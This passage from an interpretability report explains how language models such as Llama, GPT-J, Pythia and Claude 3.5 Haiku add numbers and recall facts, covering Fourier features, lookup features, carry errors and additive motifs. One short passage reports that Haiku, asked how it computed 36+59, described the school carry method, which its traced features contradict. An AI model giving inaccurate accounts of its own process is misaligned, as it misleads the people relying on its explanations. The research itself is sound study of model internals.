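| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12, which is 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |

On the circle of period 5, 18 is three fifths of a turn from zero and 4 is four fifths. They add up to one and two fifths turns, which ends 144° past zero. Each neuron's output vector is an arrow in the plane of the circle, and the neuron's activation stretches, shrinks or reverses it. The sum of the period-5 neurons' arrows points roughly to 144°, though no single neuron computes that angle.

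The circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 leave 2, 12, 22 and so on as possible answers. The neurons with a period of 20 also respond strongly and eliminate 12 and 32, but 2 and 22 share a position on that circle too. The neurons with periods of 50 and 100 barely respond to this question. Something else in the model must therefore rule out 2 a.m., and the paper doesn't identify it.

Periods 2 and 5 seem to make the answer sharper, although a number's position on the circle of period 10 already determines its position on theirs. One of the two neurons with period 2 is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other is active when two even numbers give an even sum. Setting just these two neurons to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

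Llama's neurons may also help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. The activation of a Llama neuron is a product of two readings of the residual stream:

aᵢ(x) = SiLU(gᵢ · x) · (uᵢ · x)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and gᵢ and uᵢ are fixed vectors. If one reading depends on the starting time and the other on the number of hours to add, the neuron multiplies a function of one input by a function of the other. The angle-addition identities need products of this kind. In one period-5 neuron, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves 1 after division by 5. About 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs like this in the calendar tasks. In plain addition, however, both readings of every neuron depend on both numbers. Feucht and colleagues offer the division as a hypothesis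 about why the neurons work, and they don't derive the sum from the weights as researchers have done for small networks.

Their steering experiment supports the role of the Fourier features less strongly than the ablations do. They trained probes to find the features in ordinary additions, then used the directions the probes found to change the sum during calendar questions. Changing the sum from 7 to 6 in "four months after March" should turn July into June. This worked well on average, but only when they made the features ten times their natural size, and it largely failed on some questions, including "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the team's plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of them work, calls their story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

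Weekdays fit less neatly than months. When the researchers copied sums from weekday questions into addition problems, the answers were consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5. In the steering experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. This may be because English has no standard numbering for the days of the week, but Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how the model numbers them. They also studied only one model, and only questions that count forward.

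Nobody has yet traced how the later layers turn 14 into February, and many of the errors appear to arise in that conversion. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the correct sum is 30. When the researchers copied the internal sum from such failed questions into an addition problem, the model gave the correct total 63% of the time.

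## Are heuristics and an algorithm two descriptions of the same computation?

Nikankin and colleagues labelled neurons in Llama3-8B with rules such as "the result is even", which suggests a bag of heuristics. Feucht and colleagues sorted neurons in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B by the period of their responses, which suggests an addition procedure built from waves. But any rule about remainders, including whether a result is even, can also be written as a sum of waves, so the two teams may partly have described the same neurons.

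### Writing a rule as a sum of waves

Take the rule "the sum n ends in r", and give it the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. For every whole number n, that value equals

(1/10) · Σₖ cos(2πk(n−r)/10), with k running from 0 to 9

If n ends in r, then n−r is a multiple of 10, so all ten cosines are 1 and the result is 1. Otherwise the ten angles fall on evenly spaced points around the circle, so their cosines sum to 0.

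The terms for k and 10−k are identical, which leaves a constant and five different waves, with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Zhou and colleagues found four of these five in GPT-2-XL. Fewer can be enough. With only periods 10, 5 and 2, which both GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B have, the formula gives 0.6 for the right digit and at most 0.22 for any other.

The rule "n is even" needs only one wave, since it equals (1 + cos πn)/2, so a neuron that detects even sums is a neuron with period 2. For longer periods, the rule and the wave match less closely, but the labelling procedure can hide the difference. Suppose a neuron follows the positive half of a period-10 wave that peaks at sums ending in 5, and raises the logits of numbers in the same pattern. When the sum ends in 4 or 6, the neuron is still 81% as active as at its peak. But Nikankin and colleagues' procedure counts the prompts that satisfy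 the rule and checks only that many of the highest-scoring prompts. Here those are exactly the prompts whose sums end in 5, so the neuron would get the label "ends in 5" with a perfect score.

Range rules consist mostly of waves with long periods. For example, when the rule "between 150 and 180" is applied to the numbers from 0 to 999, waves with periods above 31 account for about 90% of the variance, and waves with periods of 10 or less account for about 3%.

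This translation proves little about how a model works, because every function of the numbers from 0 to 999, even a random lookup table, can be written as a sum of waves. The formula also takes the sum n as given and doesn't explain how the model added the two numbers. It would hold for each neuron in a model that had neurons only for sums ending in 3 and 7, or in a model with ten neurons that each worked out the sum separately. So the formula can't show whether a model's neurons cover all inputs or are coordinated.

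The two descriptions imply different rules. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 can't produce a rule about multiples of 8 or 13, but Nikankin and colleagues report a neuron for multiples of 8 in subtraction and one for multiples of 13 in multiplication. For addition, the waves seem the better description, since Arora and colleagues found no clear neurons for remainders after division by 3 or 7.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

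In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case by tracing how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, completes "calc: 36+59=". They replaced the model's neurons with features, learned units that tend to be easier to interpret, and followed how the features influence one another.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". On the exact path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to a lookup feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together the two paths give 95.

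The two paths could be described both as a bag of heuristics and as an exact procedure. They look like heuristics because the lookup feature applies to only 2 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and the estimate of 92 is wrong. As a procedure, they would estimate the sum, look up its last digit and choose the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. This gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by 4 or less. Here it is off by 3, and the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The procedure needs no separate carry, because choosing the nearest number also sets the tens digit. To cover every pair of last digits, the model would need 55 lookup features, the same number as the entries in the addition table that children memorise.

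Whether Haiku runs an algorithm therefore depends on how complete its lookup table is and how often its estimate is close enough. If an estimate were off by 6 or more, this procedure would usually give an answer wrong by 10, which is the most common kind of mistake in GPT-J. One traced sum isn't enough to judge the table or the estimates, especially as Lindsey and colleagues chose examples that their method explained well, and the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

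The lookup feature also appears in text that contains no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it is active where a measurement that began at minute 6 should last about 39 minutes, so the next number is 45. It is also active in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* was founded in 1960, and its volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

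That is strong evidence that the feature does a step of addition wherever the model needs one. Later steps also depend on earlier ones. Suppressing the lookup feature changed the prediction mainly through the later features for the sum, with only a weak direct effect on the output. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also seem to pass the 9 on to the multiplication. The evidence for this last example is weaker because it comes from the traced graph alone.

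When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, its answer described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the sum in that conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model's account of its method was wrong.

### The four properties applied

The properties of an algorithm from the start of the report can now be compared across the two kinds of model:

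| | Modular addition network | Addition in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All 12,769 pairs | 97% of sums of numbers up to 300 in Llama3-8B |
| Steps that depend on each other | Within each frequency, but not between frequencies | Lookup to sum in Haiku, sum to month in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Shared intermediate result | The combined angle at each frequency | The sum, in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Short description | A few lines | Fairly short for the addition step, unknown for the rest |

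The small network and the language model both combine parallel contributions, so this feature doesn't distinguish an algorithm from a bundle of heuristics. The small network's five frequencies form one algorithm because each contributes on every input, using the same formula with a different k. In the language model, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to most problems, and knowing its rule doesn't let an interpreter predict the next neuron's.

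The strongest evidence for a single algorithm in language models is a shared intermediate result. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same internal sum for plain addition and for calendar questions. Compatible with this, Naganna and colleagues found that a single set of probes could read the answers to all four arithmetic operations within each format in Llama-3-8B.

If the model first computes a shared sum, the bag of heuristics would be the last stage of a procedure. In Llama3-8B, the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for results between 150 and 180 and for multiples of 8 are in layers 24 and 29. Llama-3.1-8B has the same number of layers, and it has already done much of the adding by layer 18. If Llama3-8B works the same way, the later neurons may only read a finished result and convert it into logits. Researchers could test this by changing the internal result after layer 18 and checking whether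 the later neurons respond to the new value. They would have to test subtraction separately, since Feucht and colleagues studied only addition.

Other stages look less like an algorithm. Feucht and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, so it probably doesn't use a general method for finding remainders to turn 14 into February. It may instead have memorised which month goes with each total.

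### Carry errors in addition

Mistakes provide a different kind of evidence, because a procedure with one weak step should fail on different problems than an incomplete set of rules would. Addition problems with carries are a good test. A model that writes one digit per token has to write the first digit of an answer before the others, and in 147 + 255 = 402 that digit depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens.

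*The Lookahead Limitation*, by Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, proposes that models look only one column ahead when adding numbers. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, the model assumes no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, it carries. If they add up to exactly 9, it has to guess. Guesses become more common with more operands. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry could be 2 or 3. Under this rule, models should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two operands and about 88% of the time with four. The accuracy of Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models, all from 2023 and 2024, fell at roughly the predicted rate as the number of operands grew.

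The rule predicts well where the errors occur, but it underestimates the models' accuracy. When one column was enough, they got 92% to 100% of two-operand sums right. When the tens added up to 9, Mistral-7B got 77% right with a carry from the units and 71% without one, and Gemma-2-9B got 94% and 80%. A model that ignored the units would average 50% over these two cases, because any guess that is right with a carry is wrong without one. So the models must have some information about the units. The predicted accuracy of 97.4% is too high because it treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. One digit pair in ten adds up to 9, so the rule should give 95%, while Gemma-2-9B reached 98.8%.

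Baeumel and colleagues also found where Gemma-2-9B handles the carry. Their earlier study had identified a group of neurons sensitive to the tens digits. Copying that group's activations from 347 + 482, which has a carry, into 347 + 231, which has none, shifted about 49 percentage points of probability from 5 to 6 for the first digit of the answer. This is evidence for a procedure in which some steps depend on others, even though the procedure doesn't look far enough ahead.

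A graded version of the idea fits better. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the 2025 model Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. They define a carry potential Φ, which is the amount coming in from the columns to the right before rounding down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so at the hundreds Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. They propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error ε and rounds down:

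carry = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

Mistakes should then cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and they did. The best fit had an error with a standard deviation of about 0.05 and explained 80% of the variance in the error rate.

When the next column of a two-number sum adds up to 9, Φ lies between 0.9 and 1.08, so both accounts predict mistakes there. The one-column rule predicts a 50% error rate throughout that range, whereas a noisy estimate of this precision would be wrong about 2% of the time at 0.90 and 42% at 0.99. The partial success of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B is more in line with the noisy estimate, though a proper comparison would fit both accounts to the same model.

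Wen and colleagues also identified the weaker part of the calculation. They trained probes on the last layer to read the current column's sum and the carry, then combined the two readings to rebuild the answer. Using the probe's column sum with the true carry gave 96.0% of digits right, while using the true column sum with the probe's carry gave 90.5%. This is the best evidence for a real procedure that the model executes imperfectly, because the parts combine by the correct rule and most of the errors come from the carry. The procedure resembles Haiku's combination of an exact last digit and a rough total. But probes on the last layer don't show how the model computed either part.

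Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% in GPT-5 and 92.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. One was the close carry error, where a model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. On problems with 15 columns that add up to 9 or 10, several models seemed to fail at each of these columns independently with the same probability p, so the chance of a correct answer would be (1−p)¹⁵.

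In the other kind of error, misalignment, the model's answer began with at least six digits of the sum that results from shifting one number sideways. This is strong evidence that the model adds column by column, because it could hardly produce those six digits without correctly adding the misaligned columns. Bie and colleagues conclude that models use "error-prone strategies" instead of a reliable implementation. The two claims can both be true, since a procedure may have the right steps and still fail too often to work across its whole domain. These results come from outputs alone, and some of the models can reason in text before answering, so the errors may not reflect a single pass through the network.

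### Multiplication errors that preserve parity

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) tested whether the noisy carry also explains multiplication errors and found that it doesn't. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the best-fitting version of the noisy carry explained the errors less well than a constant error rate did.

Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits that the model produced across 16,991 problems, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. For example, a 4 became a 2 or an 8 far more often than a 3 or a 5. A carry that is off by one always changes the parity, so it can't have caused the same-parity errors. A likelier explanation is that the model tracks several properties of the digit separately, and that parity is the most reliable of them. This favours parallel mechanisms over a single chain of steps, but it doesn't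 show whether to call them heuristics or waves, since parity is both a rule and a wave with period 2.

In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, which looks more like a carry problem. The parity effect was weaker in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, which got fewer than 30% of the problems right. Bolton and colleagues haven't yet looked for the mechanism inside the model.

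### Heuristics all the way down, or noisy algorithms?

Some interpretability researchers suggest that everything a neural network does is a bag of heuristics, a view known as the heuristics hypothesis. They define a heuristic as any simple local function whose output later functions can use. This view is useful in practice because it directs attention to the rules that turn one representation into another and allows several valid ways of dividing up the same computation.

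The hypothesis that language models consist of simple, local heuristics rules out almost nothing, because a pocket calculator and the modular addition network also consist of simple local functions. To make predictions, it would need limits, for example on how many other heuristics each one may depend on. The narrower claim that the heuristics for arithmetic are independent does make predictions, but the evidence from Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B counts against it, at least for addition.

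The opposite view, that models run real algorithms imperfectly, can be just as uninformative if every mistake is attributed to noise. It is informative only when it is used to predict which problems a model will get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did for addition. Evidence for heuristics also has limits. Sasaki and colleagues note that their methods can't completely rule out exact computation in length comparisons.

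A network can combine heuristics with an algorithm by using narrow rules to help maintain an intermediate result that the whole network uses. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, is an example. Beckmann and Queloz describe how linear probes can read the state of every square from its activations, and how changing that internal board changes which moves the network predicts to be legal. The network also relies on many local rules, such as one that updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

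### Can a mixture of mechanisms amount to understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model can understand, which they take to mean grasping connections. A model can connect different descriptions of one thing under a single concept, connect concepts to form facts, or connect facts through a general principle. In their view, the modular addition network has the last kind of understanding, because it replaced memorised sums with the procedure that links them. Critics object that language models only recombine fixed templates and struggle to find new principles during use. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a procedure fixed during training can still capture the structure of a problem.

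They describe language models as a "motley mix" of memorised text, shortcuts and more principled mechanisms, which operate in parallel like a committee whose members work "largely in isolation". The comparison fits arithmetic less well now that Feucht and colleagues have found the same addition mechanism used in several tasks. But they argue that the mixture itself isn't disqualifying, since people use shortcuts too.

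Beckmann and Queloz worry mainly about whether language models can be trusted. People can notice that a shortcut is misleading and override it, but language models seem to have no central control that does this reliably. Correct answers also don't reveal whether a sound mechanism or a collection of shortcuts produced them. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit that processed logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the statements outweighed it. As a result, the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruits.

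## How do language models recall facts?

A model that has learned to add can work out sums it has never seen, but no rule lets it work out that the Colosseum is in Italy. It must have stored that fact. Names sometimes offer clues, such as the country a surname suggests, but knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone guess that George Brett played baseball. A model therefore has to memorise some facts and find the right one when asked. It could store a separate answer for each pair of subject and question, or it could combine evidence about the subject with evidence about the question.

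*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarises the usual account. Information about the subject collects at the subject's last token. Attention heads bring information about the relation (the kind of fact requested) to the final position, where the model then retrieves the answer. In much of this research, early MLP layers perform the first step by adding what the model knows about the Colosseum to the residual stream before the model has read the question.

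### Four mechanisms that favour different answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied the retrieval step with 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The prompts covered ten relations, including athletes' sports, capital cities and the universities where scientists taught. They kept only prompts for which the right answer's logit was among the model's ten highest, and it was usually the highest. They mainly used Pythia-2.8b, a 2023 model, and found the same types of attention head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b.

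For each prompt, they listed two sets of candidates. One contained things associated with the subject, such as Rome and ruins, and the other contained answers that fit the relation, such as Albania and Egypt. Italy belongs to both. They then measured how much each component directly adds to each candidate's logit. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they could also split its contribution by source. Leaving aside normalisation, the part that comes from position k is

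Aₖ · xₖ · W_V · W_O · W_U

where Aₖ is the head's attention to position k, xₖ is the residual stream there, W_V and W_O are the head's own matrices, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Adding up these terms separately for the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens shows where the head got its information.

In a subject head, the subject accounts for more than ten times as much of the head's contribution to the right answer as the relation does. One subject head in layer 17 promotes Italy and Rome when it reads from "The Colosseum", and Paris and France when it reads from "The Eiffel Tower". For a given subject, these heads often promote the same things whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball".

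For relation heads, the ratio is reversed. They promote many countries, and their output hardly depends on the landmark. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model did no worse on average.

Mixed heads fall between these limits. One in layer 23 adds 0.96 to Italy's logit from the Colosseum's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's tokens. Another, in layer 26, adds 1.21 to Rome's logit and 1.07 to Italy's, so its output alone would favor the city over the country.

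The MLP layers at the final position also promote many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. For the Eiffel Tower, the tokens they promote most include Niger, Georgia and Zimbabwe, and France isn't in the top 50.

A simplified calculation with invented scores shows how these mechanisms can settle on Italy:

| Candidate | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers | Total |
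|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | **8.5** |
| Rome | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| France | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Egypt | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

If these were the only candidates, the subject heads alone would give Italy and Rome 44% each, and the relation heads alone would prefer France. The total gives Italy 90%. In Pythia-2.8b's actual ranking for this prompt, Italy comes first, Albania second and Rome third. This account predicts both kinds of wrong answer near the top, other countries such as Albania and other words linked to the subject such as Rome.

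### The additive motif

Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern the "additive motif". It has three conditions: several components each directly raise the right answer's logit, their outputs differ in kind, and their sum favours the right answer even where a single component doesn't. The second condition excludes a network that merely adds up copies of one mechanism. They illustrate the motif with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the answers, or it could add 1 to "true" for even numbers and another 1 for multiples of 3, against a fixed 1.5 for "false". It would then answer "true" for 12, which scores 2, and "false" for 9, which scores 1.

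On average, subject heads supply 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, leaving out several components that lower it. These shares don't show that the mechanisms are independent, because direct contributions to a logit add up in any transformer. Ablations give better evidence that each one matters. The researchers removed only a mechanism's direct path to the logits, since later layers often compensate for an ablated component. The loss rose as follows:

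| Relation | Intact loss | No subject heads | No relation heads | No mixed heads | No MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Athlete's sport | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Capital city | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Main nutrient of a food | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

All four mechanisms contribute to recall, but not all four contribute to every relation. Subject heads matter little for sports, where seven of the ten most important heads are mixed heads, which also read the athlete's name.

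The mechanisms also look less independent in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation's tokens, "plays the sport of". The preference disappeared when the researchers blocked those tokens from attending to the athlete's name. Facts about the athlete had already reached the relation's tokens, and the head read them from there. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use even more sophisticated circuits.

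Their account may partly explain the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". The heads that read B from A's tokens work in only one direction, so strengthening them doesn't help the model recall A from B. The researchers describe this evidence as indirect.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

The additive motif concerns how a model reads out stored facts, not how its early MLP layers turn "Michael Jordan" into "plays basketball". Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to reverse-engineer that step neuron by neuron, again in Pythia-2.8b. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, for each of whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

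The team at Google DeepMind first narrowed down where the lookup happens. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. The next five MLP layers look up the sport, and a head in layer 16 does most of the reading of that result. Accuracy at choosing among the three sports fell only from 100% to 98% when the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onward with a simple linear readout built from that head's weights. When they also removed the text before the name and all attention after the first two layers, the five MLP layers still got about 85% right.

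For a name of two tokens, the input to those layers is roughly a vector for the first name plus a vector for the surname. A linear readout can't work on such a sum. Whatever it scores, these totals must be equal:

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If the two real players score highly for basketball, at least one of the invented ones must too. So the MLP layers have to detect combinations of names, and the researchers tested two ideas about how they do this.

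The simpler idea was that individual neurons each recognise certain full names and write out everything the model knows about those people. Google DeepMind's experiments contradicted this in three ways:

- The MLP layers should work in parallel, but ablating the connections between them clearly reduced performance.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of ablating each neuron were almost uncorrelated between facts. The one exception was a pair of facts that were both years.
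- The neurons that pass the sport to the head in layer 16 should themselves detect the combination of names. To test this, the researchers measured how much more a neuron responds to "Michael Jordan" than its responses to "Michael" and "Jordan" separately would predict. The neuron's own activation function typically produced only about 23% of that excess, so earlier layers had already done much of the work.

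The first result is the weakest, because a layer that always changes the name's vector in the same way could also produce it. But together the results rule out the simple version.

The other idea was that the first few MLP layers act like a hash function, scrambling each name into a distinctive code with no information about sport, and that later layers look up the code. The pure form of this idea also failed. Linear probes could already read the sport better than chance in the supposed scrambling layers, and their accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Those layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. They do some scrambling, since their outputs go 60% to 70% of the way towards destroying the additive structure of the names. A mixture of scrambling and lookup is therefore still possible, but the researchers found it very hard to test.

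They did find one readable neuron, in layer 5. It tends to be more active for baseball players, and ablating it raised the loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. Like the arithmetic neurons in Llama, it seems to have other uses, since it also responds to "External" in "External links".

After six to seven months of full-time work, the team had essentially given up on understanding the neurons. *Fact Finding* argues that there may be nothing more to understand in a lookup table, because looking up arbitrary pairs of names and sports doesn't require the intermediate results that researchers could look for in a general procedure. The paper recommends treating the early MLP layers as a black box that turns names into useful vectors, and studying how later layers use those vectors.

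That is a sensible way to divide the work, but the evidence that the lookup can't be understood is limited. The team studied only 1,500 facts, all of one kind, across about 50,000 neurons in one model, and acknowledged that so few facts leave many explanations open. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) have since avoided this problem by building MLPs that store chosen facts, but they still describe the mechanisms in trained models as unclear.

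### Single neurons for famous names

In April 2026, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues reported a result in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that was much closer to the simple idea that had failed in Pythia. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they searched Qwen2.5-7B for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name. For 99% of the names, that neuron was in the first six layers.

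Multiplying the activation of the "Obama" neuron by −3 nearly eliminated the model's recall of facts about Obama. On a scale where 1 is normal recall and 0 is recall for an unknown name, his score fell to 0.12, while Trump's stayed at 0.996. Neurons for 131 of the 200 names passed this kind of test. The "Obama" neuron also usually responded to misspellings of his name, and the researchers found similar stability for acronyms and names in other languages.

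They also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set X's activations to an average over many entities, and then switched on a single neuron for the original entity. On questions the model could answer with the real name, a right answer was among the top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron for a different entity.

This is strong evidence that one neuron can determine which person Qwen2.5-7B treats a question as being about. It doesn't show that the neuron also stores the facts about that person, which later layers may supply. The interventions also favored finding an effect. Multiplying by −3 reverses and triples a neuron's contribution instead of just removing it, and Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the injected activation separately for each name. Their evidence was weaker in the six other models they tested.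 The clearest effects were for popular names, so a model may well have a neuron for Barack Obama without having one for each of 1,500 athletes.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) describes 27 neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 that each have a clear role in routing information. About 3,040 others in the layer hold knowledge in a distributed form that is hard to interpret one neuron at a time.

Even the kind of layer involved in recall may differ between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) blocked the output of five layers at a time at the subject's last token. Blocking early MLP layers harmed recall most in GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, blocking early attention layers also harmed recall substantially. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in attention layers.

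That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Early attention layers in Pythia gather the parts of a name, so blocking them would prevent recall wherever the facts are stored. In another test, Choe and colleagues cut off the layers with the most concentrated effects. Even in Qwen, cutting off the MLP layers removed 84% of the measured effect, compared with 8% for the attention layers. They think the effect for attention is small in this test because information can take other routes around a missing layer.

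### Does evidence from the subject and the relation really add up?

Later experiments support the separation between subject and relation but show that the relation reaches the final position before the subject does. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the final position's activation from one prompt to another in four models. Suppose a model is completing a prompt about the capital of France and receives an activation from a prompt about the language of Japan. If the activation is copied in middle layers, the model tends to answer "French", so only the relation has been transferred. If it is copied in late layers, the model tends to answer "Japanese".

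In Llama-3-8B, the relation began to control the answer at layer 10 and the subject at layer 20. The gap was 10 to 16 layers in all four models. The subject's information was available much earlier at the subject's token, where copying it changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, but the information hadn't yet reached the final position.

The additive account can explain the answer "French". If subject heads extract both Paris and French from "France", the copied relation only has to raise the logits of languages. But the relation could also make later heads extract the language and not the capital. The two contributions then wouldn't be independent, because the second step would depend on the first.

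In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found signs of such dependence in November. They studied facts that change over time, such as the football club that completes "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In all four models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, changing the relation (here, "played for") changed which heads read from the subject far more than changing the year did. They then removed what the most relation-sensitive heads had read from the subject, which changed the model's top answer on 52% to 67% of prompts. Doing the same for randomly chosen heads with similar contributions changed it on 8% to 12%. Chughtai and colleagues had found only a handful of subject heads in Pythia whose attention depended on the question in an interpretable way.

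The same experiments also give the best test of additivity so far, though for the year rather than the relation. The year can influence the answer through the subject's tokens, which become specific to Ronaldo in 2010, or directly, when the final position attends to "2010". Niwa and colleagues blocked one route, the other or both, and measured how far the correct answer led a competitor that was right in a different year. If G is the gain in that lead compared with blocking both routes, additivity requires

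G(subject route) + G(direct route) = G(both routes)

The two sides agreed to within 5% in three models, and the left side was 7% smaller in the fourth. Unlike the shares of the logit in Pythia, this result wasn't guaranteed by the architecture, because later layers could have responded differently when both signals arrived together. Between 73% and 82% of the prompts that benefited from either route benefited from both. The balance between the routes depended on the fact, with the subject route supplying 64% to 75% of the gain for political and other offices but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

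Information about the relation is also spread out. Popovič and Färber trained probes on four Llama and Qwen models to identify which of five relations a text expressed. Probes that received each attention head's separate contribution were right about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes received only what those heads had read from the subject's last token. Most heads' roles therefore can't be understood from the subject alone, although the model may not use all the information a probe can detect.

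### Adding evidence and adding constraints

Language models combine partial clues in a final sum both when they recall facts and when they do arithmetic. Italy fits both "associated with the Colosseum" and "is a country". Similarly, 158, 168 and 178 are the only whole numbers that fit both "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8".

Factual recall and arithmetic differ in where the right answer comes from. For the Colosseum, the subject's contribution already contains Italy, because training stored that association. The relation's contribution mainly separates Italy from Rome and other things connected with the building. A model that had never learned where the Colosseum is couldn't produce the answer by adding more evidence about countries. In arithmetic, no single contribution needs to contain the answer, so the same neurons can help with a problem that never appeared in training.

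There is some evidence that fact recall and arithmetic rely on similarly specialised weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited OLMo-2 7B by removing directions in its MLP weights that have little effect on the average loss on ordinary text. Both fact recall and arithmetic got worse, while logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text largely survived. The researchers suggest that recall and arithmetic depend on narrowly used directions. But the two may still use different mechanisms. Recall fails when an edit removes a stored association, whereas arithmetic can fail because a small error in an intermediate value can produce the wrong number.

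Understanding how a language model recalls facts isn't enough to predict its answers. Someone who understands subject and relation heads can predict that Rome and Albania will be close competitors when the model is asked which country the Colosseum is in, but has to look up what the model has stored to know that it will answer Italy.

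## Why does training sometimes produce one mechanism and sometimes many?

The network that adds modulo 113 differs from a language model such as Llama3-8B in more than size. The small network has roughly 230,000 weights, a single task and only 12,769 possible inputs. It trained on the same few thousand sums 40,000 times under strong weight decay, and every number was one token. Llama3-8B has 8 billion weights and learned arithmetic as a tiny part of predicting text of every kind, most of which it saw only once or a few times. Any of these differences could explain why researchers find one algorithm in the small network and many partial mechanisms in the language model. Networks with only some of these properties help to separate the explanations.

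### Many rules in a network that plays Othello

In the board game Othello, a player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that the new disc and another of the player's discs enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. OthelloGPT, the Othello network mentioned earlier, has eight layers and 25 million weights. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games of random legal moves.

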